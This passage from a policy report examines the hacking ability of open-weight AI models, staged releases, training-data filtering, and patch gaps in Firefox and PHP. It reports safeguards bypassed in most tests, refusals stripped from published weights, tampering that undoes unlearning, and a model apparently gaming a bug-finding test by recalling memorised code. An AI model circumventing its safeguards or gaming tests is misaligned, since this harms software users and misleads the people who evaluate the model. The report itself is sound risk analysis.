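This makes the base model a poor guide to the risk of a release. A rule that sorted models by their base, or by the computing used to train it, would have put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the same class, even though the ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. A safety test of GLM-5.2 in June could not have shown that GLM-5.3 was safe in August, so each new version needs its own tests, even if the developer describes it as an update.

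Other developers can also continue the training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a company with enough computing power and expertise could have tried to make similar gains without waiting for Z.ai. This would have been far harder for a criminal gang, which would have needed thousands of suitable practice tasks or a way to generate them. Now that Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, such a gang can use the improved model without doing that training, and anyone who wants to train it further can start from a stronger model.

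### What outside testers found

Four organisations outside Z.ai published results in September and October.

| Tester | Date in 2026 | Test | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | ExploitBench, best of three tries at each task | About 9.8 points out of 16 |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Building working exploits | 50 successes in 410 attempts |
| Irregular | October | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once |
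| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | ExploitBench, one try at each task | 8.34 points out of 16 |

Fasano and colleagues, who carried out Anthropic's assessment, report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, built 56 working exploits, compared with 50 for GLM-5.3. A difference of six in several hundred attempts could easily be due to chance.

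Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see a free rival as dangerous. Its result deserves more trust where organisations without that interest found something similar. CAISI and the Japanese institute both reported high scores for the model's skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the published model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, which supports Anthropic's result on safeguards.

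In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 had to break into one machine after another and recover when an approach failed. It completed three of the 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find bugs that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized during training. It could compare the altered program with the original, which it could not do with a company's private software.

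The Japanese results show how easily a test can miss a model's ability. According to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on a hacking test, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. Records showed that it had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the agent harness and retested both models. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

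In the corrected test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 had managed none in July, when the leading US models averaged 20. The test cost an estimated $679, or less than $17 a task. The institute cautioned that it had tested only V8, and that a real browser has further barriers that confine an attack. The flaws were also all public, so the model's training data might have included solutions. The institute also warned against taking reassurance from a low score, because users of an open-weight model can change its tools and settings until it works better.

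Z.ai's ExploitBench score from before publication corresponds to about 8.7 points, close to the 8.34 that the Japanese institute measured afterwards. If Z.ai tried to make the model less skilled at writing exploits during the two weeks, the effect was too small to show in these scores. Z.ai may have improved the model's refusals, but Irregular's results suggest that they remained weak.

### How much two weeks can help

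A delay protects a program's users only if somebody finds the flaw, the maker fixes it, and users install the fix before attackers get the model. Serious open-source bugs that Anthropic reported earlier in the year took two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, fixing a flaw reported on 14 August would take the entire delay, leaving users no time to install the fix.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the time users take. Suppose that half of the users still at risk install a fix in every period of *h* days. The share protected *t* days after the fix comes out is then

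*share protected = 1 − 2^(−t/h)*

The table applies this to a two-week delay, with invented values for *h*.

| Time for half of users to install a fix | Fix ready on day 0 | Fix ready on day 7 | Fix ready on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 30 days | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| 90 days | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Programs that update themselves, such as browsers, come closest to the first row. Many organisations are slower because they test a fix before installing it, and a waterworks may have to wait until it can safely stop the equipment. A two-week delay would make little difference to them, even if the fix were ready at once.

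Defenders had a longer head start on flaws that Z.ai's partners had found and reported before the announcement. Some defenders had also had access to Mythos Preview since 7 April. If GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits, as Anthropic's test suggests, those defenders had 143 days before anyone could download a comparable model. Z.ai's delay accounted for 14 of those days. Most of the others came from the lag in open-weight models' capabilities, which their developers had not chosen.

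A two-week delay is more useful for preparing people than for repairing software. A company can learn that a stronger attack tool is coming, decide which systems to fix first and disconnect those that don't need to be online. The developer can look for serious mistakes in its own safeguards while it can still correct them for everyone. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had published what its partners found, so that defenders outside the group could prepare for the same weaknesses.

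One developer's delay also stops helping defenders if another publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Lambert wrote that if GLM-5.3 did not spread these skills, another model would sooner or later. He thought that governments or industry groups needed to coordinate the preparations because no single company could manage them. A longer delay by Z.ai alone might have given defenders several more weeks, but probably not the months that slow-moving organisations need.

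Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". By 6 October, more than five weeks after publication, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. It is evidence against the idea that publication would lead to immediate disaster, as the release of Mirai's code nearly did. But investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on private hardware, and a group planning a difficult intrusion might need more than five weeks.

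## Kimi K3.1 Pro: limiting what a model can do before releasing it

Moonshot tried to reduce its model's skill at writing exploits before release, whereas Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 but published it with that skill more or less intact. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training so that the published weights would be less useful to attackers. It also reported results for an unfiltered version, which developers rarely do. The reduction was small. In the company's own test of exploit writing, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%.

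### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields, including programming and financial research.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this affected the model's hacking ability. As the training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data it used partway through training, and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is only partly convincing, since somebody had included the security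 exercises, perhaps to make the model better at finding bugs.

For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Customers could use the model on Moonshot's service from the day of the announcement, and the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. It published them on Hugging Face that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there lists 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as Kimi K3.

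Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which was already trained, and left security material out only in the later stages. This could stop the model from learning more from that material, but it could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the programs' usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for two other open models.

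| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the comparison. The test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21, because all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the released model solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3.

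Even if the figures are taken at face value, the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain from the new training. The training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points without the removal and by 47.7 points in the released model.

Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, then

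*chance of success within three attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³*

Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to values of *p* of about 54% and 43%. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts for each success instead of 1.8. The removal would increase the computing power needed for an exploit by nearly 30%, which would do little to stop a group that can keep trying.

### What AISI's tests add

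AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro alongside Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the one it had used for earlier models. Faisal reports the results.

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, average of 20 steps out of 23 | 2 in 10, average of 19 steps |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 in 10 | None in 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
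| Zero Energy | None in 12 | None in 12 |

In Doing Life, the models started inside a small company network with real-time antivirus software on every machine. In Doing Life Advanced, they started outside, with no passwords, and could reach only a website that AISI had deliberately left vulnerable. Two OpenAI models have broken into Zero Energy, the network without a planted route. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro got round the antivirus software and other basic protections in some runs.

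So the released model could still carry out complete attacks on modestly defended networks, at least when no defender was watching. The effect of removing the skill is unknown, because AISI did not test exploit writing or the unfiltered version. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much further training would restore the skill.

The model refused none of AISI's tasks. AISI used it as released, without having to work around any safeguards, but needed a version of Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. To limit the model's ability to do such tasks, Moonshot seems to have relied almost entirely on what it left out of the training.

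### Refusals, and why they are weak in published weights

A developer can publish a separate safety filter along with a model. The French developer Mistral has released a small open-weight filter called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against written rules. But anyone running a private copy of a model can leave the filter out, so a protection has to be in the weights to stay with every copy.

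The most common protection of this kind is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining harmful requests. This mainly changes how the model responds and leaves most of its underlying skill in place.

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals, even if the model resists trickery well on a hosted service. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered to remove refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found signs that GLM-5.2 was harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users could still circumvent its safeguards on their own hardware.

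The problem may grow with model size. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, a very large model's refusal is a poorer guide to what an altered copy could do than a small model's refusal.

Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, which left it with incomplete evidence for comparing the two models' hacking skill. A company checking its own software might have met the same refusals.

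### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Some researchers try to remove a model's dangerous knowledge as well as train it to refuse harmful requests. In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its performance on others. If this worked perfectly, an attacker who got past the model's refusals would gain little, because the model couldn't produce useful answers on that subject.

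Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that further training has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, and training a model involves a very large number of them.

Other methods aim to make the change last. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone tampering with the model and adjusts the weights so that the tampering has less effect. Researchers who invent such methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred steps of harmful training when other researchers test them. The more resistant methods also tend to damage a model's general knowledge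 and fluency.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in testing. A model may withstand one kind of tampering but fail against another, so a developer who tests only the first kind will report good results. *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions.

Even thousands of steps might be a low barrier, because Casper and colleagues point out that this many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attacker would need far more hardware, as well as suitable training material. Casper and colleagues do not know how much the need for this material would hinder an attacker.

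### Keeping knowledge out from the start

If developers filter knowledge out of the training data, the model never learns it, so they don't have to remove it later. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful further training far better than models that developers had changed after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

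Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which would let a novel with one hospital scene stay in the data without a few of its words. Removing tokens reduced medical ability by as much as removing documents but did less damage to other abilities.

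The effect of filtering also grew with model size. On medical text, the largest filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. These models were still tiny by commercial standards, with at most 1.8 billion weights according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 1,500 times as many, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues that far.

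Filtering has also failed in some cases. Casper and colleagues report that it worked when researchers removed material from whole fields of science or engineering, but worked less well for narrow topics. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company released in 2025. Developers filter in such different ways that it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeds and another does not.

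Filtering can require little computing power. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, it used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A filter for hacking material might remove instructions for setting up a firewall or a maintainer's explanation of a fixed bug.

A filtered model can also use information it has not learned if it is given that information to read. When researchers gave a relevant textbook or scientific paper to a model that knew nothing about biological threats, it answered questions about those threats well. An agent harness that searches the web might likewise find much of the information the developer removed.

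Another approach is to teach the dangerous skill but confine it to a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. This approach would suit a programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the technique only at small scale.

Developers could also publish a model that does not work without them. They might keep some of the weights on their own servers, make the model run only on approved hardware, or encrypt it so that only they can prepare the requests. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps toward a full release. Keeping weights on a server slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing weights. Existing methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction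 of the number in a leading model.

### Why hacking skill comes with programming skill

Much of the encouraging evidence for filtering comes from biology and medicine, which depend heavily on specialised facts that appear mostly in recognisable documents. Hacking depends more on skills that any good programmer needs. A programmer fixing a crash and someone writing an exploit start with much the same questions: which input caused the crash, what the program was doing at the time and why the code allowed it.

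The task also often supplies the facts a model needs. The model can read the source code of the program it is examining, the manual and the description of a known flaw, so being able to reason about this material matters more than having memorised it.

Moonshot's results are consistent with this. Its released model more than doubled Kimi K3's score on exploit writing, even though the company had removed the security material from the new training data. Either most of the skill came from general programming, or the removal missed a lot of relevant material. In the first case, a developer would have to sacrifice programming ability to reduce the skill much more. In the second, developers need better ways to recognise what to remove.

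Moonshot has a strong commercial reason to preserve its model's programming ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Neither Maier nor Constantin gives a score for the version without the removal, so it is unclear whether the removal made the model worse at ordinary programming.

A larger reduction would also make the published model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old programs that rarely get a security review. To confirm that a flaw is serious, a reviewer sometimes has to show that an attacker could exploit it, and a more limited model would be less able to help with this. Defenders who can join a restricted programme would lose little, but many of the people who maintain old software cannot join one.

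### Testing the worst case

Testing only the released version of a model can understate its risk, because other people may improve the model. In a worst-case test, the developer trains a private copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and compares that copy with existing models.

OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind on gpt-oss in 2025. It postponed the model's release in July for more safety testing and published the results with the model in August. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe training copies of gpt-oss to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse at hacking than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of hacking risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous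 than other available models, open or closed.

The study addressed a question that ordinary tests don't cover, at the last point when OpenAI could have withheld the model if the answer had been bad. Casper and colleagues report that the larger version of gpt-oss later had more than three million downloads a month. They knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

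A worst-case test will miss skills that somebody else could bring out if the developer trains the model badly or gives it poor tools. This is less of a worry for OpenAI's study than for one by a small company, because OpenAI had plenty of expertise and computing power. But better training methods and harnesses keep appearing, and someone can apply them to gpt-oss years after the test.

Moonshot measured what its model could do with and without certain training data. It did not report trying to restore the filtered model's hacking skill, so this was not a worst-case test. The unfiltered model's score of 90.5% roughly indicates what someone might achieve by adding similar material, but training aimed specifically at hacking might achieve more.

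### A rising baseline

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target". Whether a release looks safe depends on what other developers have already released. OpenAI also chose its own standard and applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

Moonshot's figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher on exploit writing than Kimi K3, which had been public since July, but no higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If attackers could already download DeepSeek's model, the comparison with that model gives the better estimate of what K3.1 Pro added to the tools they could already get. The comparison with K3 shows how far open models had come in about three months.

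One argument for the method is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download another that is equally good. Withholding it also denies the model to people with legitimate uses. But every developer can make this argument, including the next one to publish a slightly better model.

Moonshot's stated principle has a similar weakness. According to Maier, the company points out that closed models released three months or more earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. Such a rule limits how soon open-weight models may reach a given level of skill, but not how skilled they may eventually become. It also does not account for the monitoring of closed models, which may make a slightly weaker open-weight model more useful to a criminal.

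### What developers commit themselves to

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to use both the comparison with existing models and limits that do not depend on those models. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, and holding open-weight models to stricter limits than closed ones. The framework sorts releases into three zones.

| Zone | Risk that remains after the developer's precautions | Release |
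|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with further precautions | In stages, or only to selected users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended |

They want the most demanding tests to apply to open-weight models that would exceed the best closed ones, and lighter requirements to apply to models well behind them. Developers should test again after any important change to the training data, post-training or tools, which would cover an update like GLM-5.3. To deal with the rising baseline, developers should also periodically review whether releases that were each acceptable have together created too much risk.

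The framework leaves a lot to judgement. A developer has to weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the conditions in which they would use it, and society's ability to cope. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions will differ with a developer's tolerance for risk.

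Z.ai helped write the framework and publishes open-weight models itself, so it had an interest in rules that would permit its own releases. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but does not report a worst-case test of that model. It nevertheless sets a higher standard than most open-weight developers have publicly met. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June, according to The Next Web.

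Outside organisations also compare developers' promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Such an assessment can reveal a vague commitment before a company has to act on it, but it cannot establish whether the company will keep a clear one, or whether a safeguard will still work once a model's weights are published.

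The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers more broadly. DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open weights, failed, as did xAI. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most developed AI safety rules. Meta, which published the weights of several generations of Llama, rose from sixth place to fourth. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, came first. The grades cover each company's overall conduct, so they are a poor guide to the risk of any particular model.

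## Firefox and PHP: how fast fixes reach users

The people who run websites, hospitals and waterworks have defences that don't depend on what developers leave out of their models. Their main defence against a known flaw is to install the fix, which helps only if the fix reaches them before an attacker does. Two events in October 2026 showed how little time they now have to do this. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published in August, to build attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that its users did not yet have. In the same month, news of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites rely on, leaked before the fixes were ready.

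### What a published fix gives away

The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes public and when it reaches users. Open-source projects are especially prone to it because they work in public. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. But anyone can compare the code before and after a fix, and the difference points to the flaw.

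Even careful users can do little during this time, because there is no update to install. They used to be fairly safe anyway, because working back from a fix to an exploit took expertise and a lot of time, and few attackers could finish before the update arrived.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether a model that anyone can download could now do this work for an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. After an opening instruction, the model worked without help for up to 48 hours. It succeeded if it produced a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

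| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Result | All six versions compromised | No success |
| Computing for each success | About $1,000 | None to measure |
| Total research spending | More than $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Fastest success | About 12 hours | None to measure |

The six versions were the current ones from 17 September to 26 October, so keeping Firefox up to date would not have protected anyone from these attacks. They were three main releases and a small follow-up to each. Each follow-up presumably shares most of its code with its main release, so the six versions are not quite six separate tests.

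The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so GLM-5.3 might not do as well against later versions.

The failure against Chrome is hard to interpret. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded, and they name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out the following month.

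Closed models could already do this kind of work. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This result can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's, because GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix for each version. Epoch AI added evidence that the skill had spread to a model whose access no company controls.

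### What an ordinary criminal group could do with it

The $1,000 per success leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. Six successes come to $6,000, so at least 94% of the money went on other things, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A gang would have to repeat some, but not all, of that work or find somebody else's setup. The researchers were also experts imitating a beginner, and a real beginner might have got stuck before the model started work.

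Epoch AI did not test the other steps a crime requires besides an exploit. Anthropic points out that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A gang using this method would need many people to visit its page in the few days before the next update, and would then have to turn the stolen passwords into money.

Safeguards would not have been much of an obstacle. Ament and colleagues called the task a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider, including Z.ai, stopped them. A group worried about monitoring could run its own copy for two days for about $2,200, at the rate estimated earlier for GLM-5.3.

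The five criminals in Zhang's example profile could afford these sums. The experiment makes it plausible that such a group could get an exploit it once would have had to buy from a specialist. It is much weaker evidence that the group could run a profitable campaign with that exploit.

### PHP: ten weeks to write a fix, one day's warning

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the PHP emergency back to 2024. A developer fixing a problem found in an outside audit noticed signs of another in how PHP manages memory. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so.

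Every repair the team considered might break existing websites, open new ways to crash a server, or force the makers of many add-ons to make changes. The team decided by consensus, and few of its members understood this part of the code, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

The 2026 audits ended the uncertainty. On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and later used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports.

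These models are all closed, so the discovery is not evidence of what open-weight models can find. It better supports giving defenders early access, since the maintainers learned how serious the problem was before the public did. They then needed ten weeks to produce the fixes, even though the foundation made this its top priority and people eventually worked through weekends.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
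|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report how serious the problem is |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers start to spread online |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several samples of attack code |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time for the fixes |
| 23 October | Details of another PHP flaw become public |
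| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

The vulnerability IDs leaked two days before the planned release, and EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that PHP brought the fixes forward. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, passed on an advance notice in which the PHP team told users to prepare but did not describe the two flaws. Both flaws had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

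Website owners therefore knew for most of a day that something was badly wrong but could not fix it. Some took their sites offline. The flaws were soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes organisations around the world scrambling to respond.

The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain, because it came before the leak. In *PHP2Shell*, a collection of statements from the time, Tsai (2026) quotes Amazon as unsure how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Somebody might have leaked it earlier, or the attacker might have found it independently, as Calif and OpenAI had. If AI makes it common for several people to find the same flaw within weeks, keeping a flaw secret for ten weeks becomes much riskier.

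### Which attacks succeeded

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most of those addresses were only probing, but 171 had gone on to send attack code.

Far fewer attempts worked. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, though he had set them up to favour the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

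Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Another company, Dream, described a more serious campaign against firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into an organisation's network. The attackers picked 240 targets from about 19,000 firewalls they could see online and compromised 24 (the title of Dream's own report gives 25 servers). On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream thinks the attackers probably still had access to that organisation's internal network.

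Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group, partly because the attackers used Chinese AI models. It found signs of DeepSeek, Kimi and an installed copy of Claude Code. This is weak evidence that AI wrote the exploit, since attackers also use such tools for everyday programming. Its author had tailored the exploit to one make of firewall. Dozens of experts had predicted that most successful attacks on these flaws would need such tailoring.

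The need for tailoring probably explains why the disaster did not happen. In one explanation that Tsai cites, the attack works well on a quiet test machine but not on a busy public server, where other visitors' requests interfere with it. The attack may become easier. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said that his staff had an unreleased "production-grade" exploit that worked on ordinary servers under load.

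On 3 December, six weeks after the fixes, Irei was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The small number of break-ins is not enough to tell, because many owners had updated or closed their sites by the time large numbers of attackers were trying to get in. Owners also had to decide how to respond before anyone knew how hard the flaws were to exploit.

### Shortening the gap before release

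Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a project ships an update every *T* days, that its fixes enter the public code at random times in between, and that an attacker needs *b* days to turn a fix into an exploit. If every fix goes out with the next update, and *b* is less than *T*, the average time during which the attacker has an exploit and users have no update is

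*days exposed = (T − b)² / 2T*

The table uses Epoch AI's fastest time and its time limit for *b*.

| Time between updates | Exploit takes 12 hours | Exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| 28 days | 13.5 days | 12.1 days |
| 90 days | 44.5 days | 43.0 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly updates removes more than three-quarters of the exposure in both columns. Cutting attackers' time from two days to 12 hours increases exposure by about 70% with weekly updates, but only 3% with quarterly ones. Real exposure lasts longer than the table shows because some fixes spend time in a test version first and users need time to install the update.

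Projects can also keep a fix private until the update is ready, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This removes the exposure before release, provided nobody leaks the fix or finds the flaw independently. However, fewer people can check the fix, and working in private would be a considerable change for a volunteer project that does everything in public. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix prompted a scan within ten minutes.

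Secrecy also ends on the day of release, when attackers can compare the new version with the old one. Withholding the source code may not prevent this. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built complete exploits from eight of them. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

AI tools are increasing the number of fixes. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's closed model also supplied Mozilla with suggested fixes. Each fix makes users safer once they have it, but can help attackers if it becomes public before then. Ament and colleagues advise projects not to publish several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they correct.

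Defenders can use the same models to reduce the problem. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities can also help people secure their systems. For example, a maintainer might ask the model which unreleased fixes reveal the most about the vulnerabilities they repair, and release those first. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

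### The cost of hurrying

The PHP security team has started to change its rules so that a majority can decide on a fix. The PHP Foundation also set up a second security team in May and hired more people over the summer, partly because AI has increased the number of reports. Between July and mid-October the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

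Faster decisions bring back the risk that made the team hesitate. A fix to a part of PHP that nearly every request uses can stop a website from working or break an add-on its owner depends on. An organisation that skips testing to install such a fix sooner may cause its own outage. The sites that closed on 20 and 21 October chose a planned outage instead. That was probably sensible for a news site, but a hospital would find it much harder to shut down its booking system.

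A hurried fix can also be incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the November updates had to complete a fix from October. The rush may not have caused the mistake, since the team had been working on the problem for ten weeks by then.

Another flaw became public two days after the October fixes. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP was still preparing a fix on 19 November. Users could switch off the affected feature, but they waited almost four weeks for an update. A browser with weekly releases would have shipped about four updates in that time.

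### Who can install a fix quickly

Once a fix is out, the speed of installation depends a great deal on who looks after the system.

| System | How soon a fix can arrive | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | Within about a week | Waiting for the next release |
| Professionally managed websites | Within about a day of the PHP release | Finding and updating every server |
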